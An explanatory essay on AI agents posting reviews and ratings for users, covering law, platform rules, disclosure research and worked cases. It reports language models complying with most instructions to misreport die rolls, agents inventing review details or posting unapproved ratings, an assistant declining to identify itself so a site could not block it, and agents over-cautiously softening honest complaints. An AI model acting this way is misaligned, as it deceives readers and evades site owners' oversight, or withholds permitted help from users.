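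CCS dealt first with the director and 47 businesses. The director admitted to aiding and abetting unfair practices and agreed to stop. Forty-five of the businesses admitted buying the reviews and must find and remove the fakes, report their progress to CCS, and display an apology for six months on their websites, on their social media accounts and at their premises. The other two refused to give undertakings on CCS's terms, and CCS is still investigating them. A public apology may hurt a business such as a hair salon more than a moderate fine, because the customers the reviews were meant to fool will read it.

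### AI-written text under the sites' own rules

Review sites may set stricter rules than the law does. The large ones require reviewers to write about their own experience, but they disagree about AI. At the end of 2024, ABC News reported that Amazon and Trustpilot would accept AI-assisted reviews that reflected a genuine experience, but Yelp's guidelines required reviewers to write their own text.

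The review-service company Bazaarvoice takes the same position as Amazon and Trustpilot, and its team looks first at reviewers' patterns of behaviour. Debbarma calls relying only on AI detectors a flawed strategy, because they can't always tell fraud from honest use of AI. Even so, a shop that uses Bazaarvoice can discourage AI in the guidelines on its own review form. An agent would therefore have to read each shop's form, since a headphone review that one shop welcomes could be discouraged at another.

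Yelp's rule is easier for a moderator to explain. People who write their own reviews also have to think about what happened, and they are less likely to publish invented details, such as a friendly waiter who never existed. But the rule excludes people who can't write well in the site's language, and it doesn't cover star ratings posted without text.

Sites themselves have made it harder to separate a user's own review from an assisted one by helping people write. In 2023, Yelp added suggested topics to its review form, such as food and service, and marked each one off as the reviewer covered it. Reviewers still choose their own words, but the suggestions influence what they mention. A guest who wanted to complain about the lift might add a sentence about the breakfast because the form suggested it. Bazaarvoice would go further and let AI do the prompting. It reports that 54% of consumers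 are happy to share an opinion if someone asks them to rate a product, which suggests that many customers who don't leave reviews need to be asked more than they need someone to write for them.

The table applies the British definition, Bazaarvoice's policy, an own-text rule like Yelp's and a purchase check to the five levels of delegation. Several entries are inferences from the wording, because the rules were written with chatbot users and companies running bots in mind.

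| Level | British definition | Bazaarvoice's policy | Own-text rule | Purchase check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent polishes the user's text | Genuine | Allowed | Probably allowed | Passes |
| 2. Agent drafts from a stated verdict | Genuine if the facts are right | Allowed | Not allowed | Passes |
| 3. Agent infers, user approves | Genuine if the user really agrees | Apparently allowed | Not allowed | Passes |
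| 4. Agent infers and posts unseen | Doubtful, and probably fake if the agent used only averages | Unclear, unless the text distorts the experience | Not allowed with text, unclear for stars alone | Passes |
| 5. No experience, or several accounts | Fake | Fraudulent if meant to mislead | Not allowed | May pass for an unused booking, should fail for invented guests |

The own-text rule separates level 1 from level 2, where the agent starts writing the text. The step from level 3 to level 4 poses a greater risk to readers, because the user no longer sees the verdict before it is posted. The purchase check produces the same result for all four levels that start from a real stay.

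### What verification can establish

*Tackling Fake and Misleading Reviews*, a policy paper that the British consumer organisation Which? wrote before the 2024 Act passed, distinguishes two kinds of verification. A site can check the user, for example by asking for an email address or government ID, or check a particular transaction, for example by linking the review to an order number.

Checking the user helps show that the reviewer exists and, if the check is strict, that they are counted only once. Checking the transaction shows that the reviewer paid for something, and usually that they received it. Neither check shows whether the opinion is the reviewer's own or, as Which? points out, whether the seller paid for it.

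An agent signed in to its user's account passes both kinds of check because the account and the order are genuine. A site could also ask the user to confirm the star rating with a fingerprint or face scan, as OpenAI does before a dot spends money. That would prove that the user was present, but not that they had read the review, and many people would refuse to scan their face just to rate a product.

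Stricter checks also keep out honest reviews. Which? notes that people may not want to hand over personal details, and that a customer who walked out because a business treated them badly has useful information for others but no receipt. It wants online shops to require verification where they already hold the order, because the customer then doesn't have to do anything extra. Elsewhere, it would let sites verify less if they moderate more.

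Readers may also misunderstand the badges. Different sites use different words for similar checks, and some labels involve no check at all. Google's Local Guides and Yelp's Elite members can look verified when they aren't, and Which? found brokers selling reviews from accounts with these labels. Brokers also used old accounts with a genuine history, which get past checks on the user.

Programmes that reward volume would particularly suit agents. Amazon used to rank its most prolific reviewers on a public leaderboard, which agents told to rate everything would have filled in weeks. Sellers approached the top reviewers, and reporters linked many of them to suspected paid reviews, before Amazon ended the programme in late 2022.

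### Why removal totals are hard to read

Many platforms say that their automated checks stop most fake reviews before anyone sees them. Outsiders can't confirm this because platforms reveal little about the signals they use, since fraudsters could use that information to avoid detection.

The number of reviews a site removes doesn't by itself show how well it controls fakes. Suppose one site receives 100 fakes and removes 90, while another receives 2,000 and removes 900. The second site removes ten times as many but still displays 1,100 fakes, compared with 10 on the first. If honest customers start to use agents and a site deletes their reviews by mistake, those deletions will also raise its count and make it look more vigilant.

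Outside tests are more informative. Which? researchers paid a broker to place a review that said, in French, that the company and its reviews were fake, which should be about as easy to detect as a fake review can be. They got fake reviews onto a wide range of major platforms. Which? also built its own model to check Google's and Apple's app stores, using signs such as bulk posting and unusual length, and found many suspicious reviews that the stores had let through. The tests are a few years old, and the platforms' systems have probably improved since, partly because the CMA obtained commitments from Amazon and Google to find fakes better and punish repeat offenders.

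### May the agent use the account at all?

A site can also object to an agent using a customer's account at all, regardless of what it would post. The main case is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser has an assistant that can shop inside the user's Amazon account. The lawsuit is about shopping, but an agent that posts reviews has to get into the account in the same way.

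Before the release of Perplexity's Comet assistant, Amazon told the company that Perplexity's AI products would not be allowed to use Amazon's store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to have the assistant identify itself in the short text a browser sends to a website. That identification would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of the store, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots* (2026).

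On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled that order. Amazon's main claim relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, which applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the assistant takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions such as where to click. Only the user's browser contacts Amazon. The court concluded that it is the user who accesses Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool. A similar claim under California law failed for the same reason.

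McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, adds that the judges worried ordinary people could face criminal charges for using an agent if its entry counted as hacking. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, called the result right both legally and technically.

Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that site owners are best placed to guard against the "rogue actions and unintended consequences" of powerful agents, as MLex (2026) reported. That argument is somewhat persuasive for reviews, since a site that can't tell agents from people can't estimate how many of its ratings are guesses. The court denied the request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case is now back in the district court, where Amazon filed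 an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges.

The ruling leaves sites another way to keep agents out. In a footnote, the judges wrote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with users. Eric Goldman, the law professor who runs the blog where McCarthy's article appeared, asks what that means for users, who might now be the ones Amazon could sue. He also warns that people could unknowingly break contracts unless they looked up the rules of every site they visited.

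Amazon has already invoked its terms against another agent. In September 2026, people who sent Meta's Muse to shop there began to see a message saying that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating the Conditions of Use they had agreed to. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon objected to Muse browsing without identifying itself and apparently storing customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can't see passwords. Amazon also has an interest beyond security, since it complained that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages.

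The hacking claim might turn out differently for agents that run in the cloud. Comet ran on the user's own machine, and the judges limited their decision to the facts before them. OpenAI's dots have their own cloud browser, so the page request comes from a computer the user doesn't own. A court could still decide that the user is the one accessing the site, just as someone who rents a computer by the hour would be, but the Ninth Circuit hasn't ruled on that.

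A site's ban on agents restricts who posts a review, regardless of who wrote it. A guest who dictates "three stars, lovely breakfast, terrible lift" and has an agent post it breaks the ban, while a guest who pastes in an agent's invented review without reading it does not, though that may break other rules. The ban also most restricts users who can't fill in the form themselves, unless the site exempts assistive software.

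Makers of agents may try to apply the Ninth Circuit's reasoning to the reviews themselves. They could argue that if the assistant is a tool and the user is the one accessing the site, then the user is also the one posting the review, even at level 4, where the agent posted three stars while the user was asleep. But the court left open whether Perplexity could be liable for its assistant's actions in other contexts.

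## Whether an agent's part in a rating should be disclosed

Amazon wants agents to identify themselves so that it can decide which ones to let in. A traveller choosing a hotel has less use for that information. If the guest picked the three stars, it hardly matters which software filled in the form. A label such as "posted with AI" could refer to any of four facts:

1. Software worded the text.
2. Software inferred the verdict, and the user never gave a number.
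3. Software published the post without the user's approval.
4. The user or the agent's maker has a material connection to the seller, which means a tie, such as a job or a commission, that would change how readers weigh the rating.

### What readers need to know at each level

Travellers don't need to know that software worded a review. A label would discourage them from inferring much from the review's length, but if agents polish most reviews, most will carry the label and people will stop noticing it.

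A rating that the agent infers is different, because it only estimates the guest's judgement. If the guest reads the estimate and really agrees with it, readers no longer need a label warning them that the rating was inferred.

Posting a review the user hasn't approved is a different problem from inferring the user's verdict. A hotel guest might dictate "three stars, terrible lift" and tell the agent to post the review without showing it first. If the agent adds a sentence about a friendly waiter, the verdict is still the guest's, but nobody has checked that sentence. Travellers can therefore rely on the stars more than on the text.

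The user's ties to the seller matter however much the agent contributes, since correcting the spelling in a hotel manager's review of their own hotel doesn't make it impartial. The ties of the agent's maker matter once the agent has some choice over what to post. If the maker earns a commission on bookings, an agent that suggests four stars when three would be fair is helping its maker, and the guest may not know about the commission.

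| Level | Software wrote the text | Software chose the stars | User didn't approve the post | Ties to the seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent polishes the user's text | Not needed | Doesn't arise | Not needed | The user's |
| 2. Agent drafts from a stated verdict | Not needed | Doesn't arise | Needed if the agent added details | The user's, and the maker's if the agent chose what to mention |
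| 3. Agent infers, user approves | Not needed | Not needed if the user really agreed | Doesn't arise | Both |
| 4. Agent infers and posts unseen | Not needed | Needed | Needed | Both |

Level 5 isn't in the table because disclosure can't make it acceptable. A review labelled "written for someone who never stayed here" wouldn't deceive anyone, but it wouldn't belong on a page of guest reviews.

### A label that nobody can miss

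The FTC's rule on fake reviews requires disclosure only from certain company insiders, so it doesn't require anyone to reveal an agent's part. But its standard for disclosures is a useful model. A disclosure must be "clear and conspicuous", and online it must also be unavoidable, so readers see it without having to click or hover. FTC staff accept a disclosure in the first line of a review, even one as short as calling the product "my wife's company's". They warn that some platforms' built-in disclosure tools produce labels that are too small, faint or brief.

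By that standard, a small robot icon that readers have to click for an explanation would not be enough. A written review would meet it by opening with "My AI agent chose these stars from my booking records, and I haven't checked them." A star rating with no text has nowhere to put that sentence, so only the site could display the label.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers AI-written text and AI agents, and its duties have applied since 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers postponed other parts of the Act that summer but left these duties in place, as the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. In its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the European Commission explains how it interprets the article,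 but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

One duty requires the makers of AI systems to put machine-readable marks on generated text and to provide tools that detect the marks. Correcting grammar doesn't trigger this duty, so level 1 is exempt. Assistive technology that only transforms a disabled person's own input without changing its meaning is also exempt. At level 2, an agent that turns six words into a ninety-word review has generated new text, which its maker would apparently have to mark.

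A bare three-star rating at level 4 would probably need no mark, because the Commission excludes browser actions that people aren't meant to see directly and very short outputs of numbers, symbols or letters. So the duty covers a paragraph that an agent writes around a guest's own verdict, but not a star rating that the agent chose by itself. That makes sense for a law about synthetic content, but travellers need to be told when an agent chose the rating, not when it only worded the guest's verdict.

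Another duty requires an agent that interacts directly with people to disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. People must be able to notice the disclosure, so a hidden mark isn't enough. This duty very likely applies if the hotel manager replies to the review and the agent answers. It is less clear whether a traveller who only reads the review is interacting with the agent. The Commission describes interaction as a two-way exchange, but it also lists AI bots on social networks among the systems covered.

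The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so the guest has no duty under Article 50. The exemption also covers a third duty, to label AI text on matters of public interest. Professional publishers can omit that label if a person reviews the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, but the Commission doesn't count "cursory editorial approval" as review. Tapping "accept" on forty unread drafts wouldn't count either.

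### How people react when they learn that AI was involved

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, and in every one people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that students' trust fell by 16% when a professor disclosed using AI for grading, investors' trust in a firm fell by 18% when its advertisements disclosed AI, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. Softer wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the work, didn't prevent the loss of trust. According to the abstract of Schilke and Reimann's paper, *The transparency dilemma*, people saw the use of AI as less legitimate, and trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

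Online profiles show a similar effect. In 2019 Jakesch and colleagues showed people real Airbnb profiles. Participants trusted hosts less if their profiles were labeled as written with an AI assistant, as *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) recounts. Humans had written all the profiles, so the label alone lowered trust. People believe that some of the texts on review sites are AI-written and others aren't, and the loss of trust appears under that condition, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026).

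In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues had 261 people in Japan read texts such as apology letters, news reports and diary entries, and rate the supposed author. The researchers then claimed that AI had generated or edited a certain share of the text, from 0% to 100%, and asked for new ratings. Trust generally fell, most sharply for social and personal writing, though people who knew more about AI were more forgiving. The readers had already formed an impression of a human author, so the new ratings may reflect the shock of finding out as well as the effect of a label.

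Readers could reasonably penalise a star rating that an agent inferred, since they should give its guess less weight. But people also seem to penalise help with wording alone. In an experiment with 547 people, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found a penalty for messages AI had only assisted with, as well as for those it had written entirely. A general "AI-assisted" label would therefore harm the guest who dictated three stars, and travellers still couldn't tell from it whether an agent had chosen the rating.

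Readers can lose trust in an author and still believe the text. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) found in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited other effects. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), people read identical policy messages attributed to an expert AI model, a human policy expert or no one. The AI label didn't make the messages less persuasive, though describing the model as an expert may have contributed to that result.

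A label can make people take a text more seriously. *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, reports a field experiment with 152,634 users of an Asian car-sales site, where the average car cost about $62,000. Some users saw a summary of a car's reviews that listed strengths and weaknesses, either unlabelled or labelled "AI-Generated". With the label, requests for a dealer appointment rose from 2.51% to 2.97%, but purchases fell from 70 to 38 in groups of similar size. When the summary contained only praise, the label made almost no difference to purchases (87 against 85). The researchers suggest that people thought the AI had processed a large number of reviews, so both the strengths and the weaknesses seemed better founded.

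People expect software to be good at summarising hundreds of reviews, but not at guessing how a stranger slept. None of these experiments labelled an individual rating to show who had chosen the stars, so how strongly readers would react to such a label is unknown. The experiments do give a good reason for the label to state who chose the rating and to avoid the term "AI-assisted".

### Why honest users lose out

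Suppose that disclosing an agent's part costs a user an amount *d* in lost trust, that being found out costs a larger amount *e*, and that the chance of being found out is *q*. Staying silent is cheaper on average whenever

*q* × *e* < *d*

Schilke and Reimann found that people lose more trust when someone else exposes their use of AI than when they disclose it themselves. But if exposure loses them twice as much trust, staying silent still loses less on average when the chance of exposure is below one half. Readers are unlikely to expose anyone, since the people in Meng and colleagues' experiment did little better than chance at recognising generated reviews, and a star rating without a review gives readers no text to examine.

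Users who don't disclose an agent's part in a rating may also gain from the better writing. In one study in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 802 readers could entrust up to 20 pence to the writer of a paragraph. On average, they gave writers who had used AI 1.56 pence more than those who hadn't. The advantage was largest where the AI had most changed how readers saw the writer.

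A hotel guest who posts under a screen name may not care what strangers think, and the site's reaction probably matters more. On a site that requires reviewers to write their own text, a guest who admits that an agent wrote it may lose a review that would have stayed up if they had said nothing.

Partial disclosure can also mislead readers about the ratings that carry no label. Suppose agents chose the stars for 400 of a site's 1,000 ratings, and only half of those 400 are labelled. Of the 800 unlabelled ratings, agents chose 200. A traveller who assumes that guests chose all the unlabelled ratings themselves will be wrong about one in four of them.

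Agents could add the label automatically, so users wouldn't have to choose between honesty and a better reception. A maker that did this alone would risk losing customers to one that didn't, so a labeling requirement would have to cover all makers. Some users would still copy an agent's draft and paste it by hand. The trust penalty might shrink as AI use becomes normal, but nobody knows yet, according to the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*.

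### Why a label can't fix the average

Even if every agent disclosed its part, the hotel's score could still mislead travellers. The hotel has 212 ratings with an average of 4.30. If agents add 100 five-star ratings, each clearly labelled in the first line, the average rises to (212 × 4.30 + 100 × 5) / 312, or 4.52. A traveller who books after comparing only that score with the 4.4 of the hotel down the road never sees the labels.

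FTC staff say a business can ask employees to review its products if they clearly disclose their jobs. But they add that if those reviews materially raise the average rating, the business may still be violating the FTC Act, because people might look only at the stars. The staff don't mention agents' guesses, but the same reasoning applies to them because it doesn't depend on who wrote the reviews.

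Only the site can change how it calculates and displays the score. Yelp and Tripadvisor already publish warnings about suspected fraud, and *How Fake Review Alerts Help the Platform* (2026) treats these warnings as disclosures by the platform. A site could show a separate tally for agents' ratings, give them less weight, or rely on machine-readable marks that agents attach when they post.

A site could tally guests' and agents' ratings separately. A hotel's page might show "4.3 from 212 guests" beside "5.0 estimated by 100 agents". This keeps every rating and lets travellers decide how much to trust the agents' estimates. The privacy objection is strongest at small hotels. If the agents' tally goes from zero to one the day after a guest checks out, the owner can guess who uses an agent, and may wrongly infer that the guest has a disability. The site could hide the agents' tally until it had,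 say, ten ratings. It should also sort ratings by who chose the stars, not who filled in the form, so that a guest who dictates "three" because they can't type counts as a guest.

A site could give agent ratings a lower weight. If each counted for a quarter of a guest's rating, the average would rise only to 4.37. This keeps the page simple, but a fixed discount stops working as the number of agent ratings grows. With 2,000 five-star agent ratings at the same weight, the average would reach 4.79. A site could instead cap the agents' total weight at the number of independent ratings that would carry the same information. If the agents' errors had a correlation of 0.3, 100 of their ratings would be equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones, and the average would be 4.31. A bias shared by the agents would still affect the average, but the cap would limit how much.

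Weighting agents' ratings fairly raises a privacy problem. A rating from an agent that found its user's message about the lift deserves more weight than one from an agent that only looked at the hotel's average, but the site could tell them apart only by learning what each agent had read. Few guests would want a booking site to inspect their messages to make their three stars count for more. A flat weight avoids this problem but treats good and bad guesses alike.

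**Machine-readable marks.** Both of those methods require the site to know which ratings agents chose. An agent could mark each rating to show whether the user stated the verdict, the user approved it, or the agent inferred it and the user hasn't seen it. This would cover star ratings without text, which the EU's marking duty seems to leave out. Sites would have to promise not to block marked posts. Otherwise, agents' makers would have the same reason to omit the mark that Perplexity had for not identifying its shopping assistant to Amazon.

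A mark could also be used to track people. If it contained an identifier for the user or the agent, companies could connect a hotel review to a review of a clinic on another site. The Commission believes marks on AI content should show how the content was created, without processing information about who created it. The three-value mark needs no personal identifier. The agent's maker could sign it with a key shared by all its users. The signature would make the mark hard to forge and would reveal only which company's agent the guest used.

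Sites could also give users a reason to want the mark by labeling qualifying ratings "stars chosen by the guest", without mentioning AI. Bazaarvoice already puts a trustmark on reviews that pass its authenticity checks. A dishonest agent maker could have its agent claim that the guest had chosen the stars. But that would be a specific false statement that the agent's log could disprove, whereas a missing AI label might only be an oversight.

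## What an agent should refuse, ask about or post

Labels help only with ratings that belong on the site. Before posting, an agent must decide whether to go ahead, ask the user or refuse. On one view, the agent is just a tool, and the user is responsible for whatever it posts. On a stricter view, an agent may post only a verdict that the user has stated and approved. On the strictest view, only people should post.

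### The user answers for the post

Users should answer for the reviews their agents post, just as drivers can't blame cruise control for a speeding ticket. This gives an angry hotel manager a named person to complain to, and it leaves users free to decide how much care a hotel review deserves. Google already holds users responsible in its terms for what Gemini does during a task, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* makes people responsible for what the agents they build or deploy do through browsers and connected systems.

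But responsibility changes little unless somebody notices the mistake, and nobody notices when an agent posts three stars instead of two. By the time the traveller could discover the error, they have already booked, and the user may never look at the review.

Delegating can also make people less honest. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had participants watch ten die rolls in private and report the results. They earned one cent per point reported, so reporting a two as a six earned them four extra cents. Some reported their own rolls, while others had a machine report for them. The honesty of those who used a machine depended heavily on how they instructed it.

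| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

The first experiment randomly assigned 597 people to a method, so dishonest people choosing the dial can't explain the gap. A second experiment let 801 people decide whether to delegate at all and found almost the same figures.

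In the die-roll experiment, participants who turned the dial towards profit never had to ask for a lie. The instruction "Get me whatever discounts are going" works in much the same way. If the agent finds a shop that gives coupons for five-star reviews, it can post one, and the user gets the coupon without having asked for false praise. Requiring users to choose the number of stars is closer to having participants write the rule for each die roll, which kept more of them honest. But most hotel guests gain nothing by lying about their stay, so the result matters mainly for ratings that carry a financial reward.

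Human and machine agents also behaved differently. In a later experiment, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, some for a human agent and some for a language model. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and they did so no more often with machines than with people. Human agents carried out only about 25–40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 95% of such instructions in the die task and about 60% in a second task, where cheating meant under-reporting income taxed for the Red Cross.

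Köbis and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which are well behind current models, so the percentages may have changed a good deal. Their findings about safeguards are probably more durable. A general reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness was less effective than a flat ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's own instructions. The team found this discouraging, since nobody can write a separate ban for every task. But reviewing is common enough to deserve its own ban, and a developer could write "Never review a place the user hasn't been" in a minute.

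### The user states and approves the verdict

Requiring the user to state a verdict and approve the draft guards against two separate mistakes. The stated verdict keeps the agent from guessing the star rating, and the approval step lets the user remove details the agent invented, such as a friendly waiter.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives this view some support. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's October 2026 announcement of a new edition, lists faithfulness to human intent among five values that now organise the document. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage on what that involves. The model may help users think about what they would want on reflection, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of their eventual choice "as a decision the user has already made". The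 passage is about things like angry emails that a user might regret, and it doesn't mention ratings. Still, an agent that infers three stars from a guest's message about a lift is making this kind of prediction, and it treats the prediction as a decision if it posts the rating as the guest's verdict.

People get tired of approving things. An earlier edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) warned that asking users to confirm trivial actions could get them into the habit of confirming everything. Suppose an agent drafts 200 ratings a year and 20 of them contain a mistake. A user who reads every draft should catch most of the mistakes. If the user gets bored and reads only one draft in four, about 15 mistakes go online as approved ratings. Readers might be better off with a label saying that nobody had checked the ratings.

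Agents can avoid much of this by asking users for a rating instead of asking them to approve one. Users can't answer "How many stars?" by clicking "accept". They can still tap five without thinking, but they could do that before agents existed. The agent can then post the user's rating without further approval, because it has added nothing to it. It needs approval only for text it has written, and if the user ignores the question, it posts nothing. The user in the example might answer 40 of the 200 questions and read a few drafts.

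### Only people post

A site that bars agents from posting can explain its rule to readers in one sentence. The rule doesn't depend on an agent's judgement or on users reading drafts, and no account can post more ratings than its owner has time to submit. The die-roll results also give the rule some support. People were most honest when they reported their own rolls, and after trying both reporting and delegating in the later experiments, 74% said they would prefer to do the task themselves in future.

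Google came close to this rule for social media when it launched auto browse. 9to5Google reported that Gemini could prepare a post but the user had to press the button. Such a rule controls only who submits a review, and pressing a button proves very little about whose opinion it is, which is what readers care about. A user can press it under a paragraph about a hotel they never visited, or under three stars that the agent chose and nobody considered. The rule also stops a guest who can't use the form from posting a review they dictated word for word. And it loses reviews from guests with moderate opinions who would answer a five-second question but would never open a review page.

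Of the three positions, the strongest is that an agent should post only a verdict the user has stated, provided that agents ask rarely and ask for the verdict itself. The AI companies' own rules include part of this requirement.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid

Anthropic has the most explicit rule on reviews. Its current policy, which took effect on 12 November 2026 according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, names fake reviews alongside sockpuppets (false identities that one person controls). It bans using fake personas or impersonating real people to mislead anyone about a message's source or how widely people hold a view. It also bans getting around other platforms' terms, which would presumably include a booking site's rule against agents. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* adds examples for agents, which must not manipulate online polls, run multiple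 accounts to evade detection, produce artificial likes or comments, or impersonate people without their consent.

These rules clearly cover the furious guest with four accounts but fit the sleeping guest at level 4 less well. That guest told the agent to rate everything, so the agent has consent to use the guest's name, and the account and the stay are both real. Travellers still mistake the agent's guess for the guest's opinion, but the policy's wording concerns false identities more than guessed opinions. The ban on artificial likes might cover the agent that likes twenty posts every morning to maintain its user's network, although Anthropic lists that ban next to click farms and influence operations, which suggests it is aimed at abuse "at scale".

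OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" but don't mention reviews. The company's rules for merchants who sell through ChatGPT forbid fake reviews, fabricated endorsements and inflated likes, and its restrictions on political campaigning forbid fake endorsements, testimonials and public comments. The campaign rules also bar people from using OpenAI's tools to produce individualised campaign messages for distribution, even if a person reviews each message first. So in politics, at least, the company doesn't treat a person's approval as enough.

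Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) doesn't mention reviews either. It forbids impersonating someone without explicit disclosure in order to deceive, and deceiving people by claiming that only a human created generated content. An agent would break the second rule if it wrote "I typed every word of this myself" in a review, but apparently not if it just wrote "I slept badly."

All three companies want a person involved in actions with serious consequences. OpenAI requires human review before anyone automates high-stakes actions in areas such as employment, housing and credit. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review AI recommendations in similar areas, and Google bars automated decisions that materially harm people's rights in such fields unless a human supervises. A hotel review falls well below these thresholds. Users can loosen some everyday precautions. Mowshowitz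 notes that the new Model Spec lets users override its section on controlling an action's side effects, which nobody could override before. So if a user explicitly says "post without asking me", the agent might do so.

### Five questions before posting

An agent could work through these questions each time it considers posting a rating or review:

1. Did the user have the experience that the post describes? If not, refuse. If the records leave it unclear, ask.
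2. Has the user stated a verdict? If not, ask for one, and post nothing without an answer.
3. Does the user, the agent's maker or anyone else involved have a stake? Disclose an ordinary tie, such as a friendship. Refuse if somebody is paying for a particular verdict.
4. Has the user approved the post? If it contains anything that the user didn't supply, show the user the draft.
5. Do the site's rules allow it? If they bar only posting by agents, give the user the text to post. If they also bar AI writing, give the user their own notes and a link to the form.

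The order isn't fixed. An agent may as well look up the site's rules before asking the user anything, since it can do that alone.

### A friend's restaurant

A user types, "Maya's restaurant opened last night. Give it five stars and say the pasta is great," but hasn't been there. The agent should refuse, even if the pasta is great, because the review would describe a meal the user never had.

If the agent can't tell whether the user has been to the restaurant, it can ask, "When did you eat there?" It doesn't need a receipt, since people pay in cash or let friends pay for them, and users would soon abandon an agent that cross-examined them about a meal. Eating Maya's cooking at home doesn't count as visiting the restaurant, though the user could honestly mention it in a post that made this clear.

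The agent can still announce the opening on the user's own social media page, where wishing a friend luck doesn't imply that the user has eaten there, or book a table for Friday. After eating there, the user can post a review like any other customer. The review should mention that the owner is a friend, though some sites may still not accept it.

### Five stars for a coupon

In this case, the user has worn the headphones for a month, and the seller has emailed to offer $10 off the next order in exchange for a five-star review. The user tells the agent, "Get me the coupon."

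If a user asks an agent to claim a coupon offered for a five-star rating of some headphones, the agent should decline, because the payment depends on the verdict. The request doesn't show what the user thinks of the headphones. The agent could ask, but a user who knows about the coupon has a reason to say "five". The agent can't tell whether that answer is sincere, and perhaps the user can't either. The agent can offer to post whatever rating the user would give without the coupon.

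Some users will find this irritating, especially those who love the headphones and would like their $10. They lose the discount because the seller made it conditional on five stars. If the shop had offered the coupon for any review, good or bad, the agent could have posted the user's rating and disclosed the discount, if the site accepts such reviews. Disclosing that the seller paid specifically for five stars would also be honest, but the review wouldn't be worth posting because readers would have good reason to ignore the rating.

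### A truthful bad review

A user asks an agent to write and post a one-star review of a plumber who left a pipe dripping, came back two days late and, according to the user, charged twice.

An agent asked to post a dissatisfied customer's review of a plumber should post it. The agent is more likely to err by being too cautious, whether by refusing, talking the user out of it or adding that the plumber was at least polite. If agents posted all the praise from 70 satisfied customers but discouraged a third of the complaints from 30 dissatisfied ones, 78% of the plumber's reviews would be positive instead of 70%, though softening any one review might look like good manners.

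An agent can check the facts in a review without softening it. Suppose the user's bank records show one payment of $240 and a temporary hold for the same amount, which the bank will release. The agent should point this out before posting, because the user would probably not want to make a false accusation. The review should keep the complaints about the drip and the late visit, and the one-star rating if the user still wants it. The agent should also ask about a word like "thief", which goes beyond what the user saw. It should then show the user the draft and post it once they agree.

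### One star unless they refund me

Another user wants $80 back for a suitcase whose wheel came off. "Tell them they'll get one star if they don't pay."

The agent can ask for the $80 refund, quote the shop's returns policy and mention the broken wheel, and the user can separately give the suitcase one star. Threatening to post that rating unless the shop pays puts a price on it. If the shop pays, it has in effect bought the user's silence, and the next buyer never learns about the wheel. If the shop refuses, the one-star review that follows may be honest, so the threat harms readers most when it succeeds.

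A person might try this once or twice a year, after a really bad purchase. An agent could put the same sentence in every refund request it sends, and shops would soon budget for it. OpenAI's policy also bars using its services for threats and intimidation. OpenAI may have written that rule for more serious threats than one over a suitcase, but it would give the agent grounds to decline.

The agent can pursue the refund first and ask the user for the rating afterwards, so that the rating can take the refund into account without being traded for it. A user may well go from one star to three because the shop apologised and paid within a day, and the review can report both the wheel and the apology.

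### Every driver, every ride

A user who takes about 300 rides a year tells the agent to rate every driver. The user has real experience of each ride. The agent knows the route, the fare and how late the car was, but not whether the driver was texting at the wheel.

Users will often propose a rule such as "Five stars unless I complain." This is better than leaving the agent to guess, because the user has said what silence should mean, and many passengers already rate rides this way. But users may stay silent for reasons other than satisfaction. If a passenger was frightened by the driving but took a phone call after getting out and forgot to complain, the agent would post five stars, recommending the driver to the next passenger.

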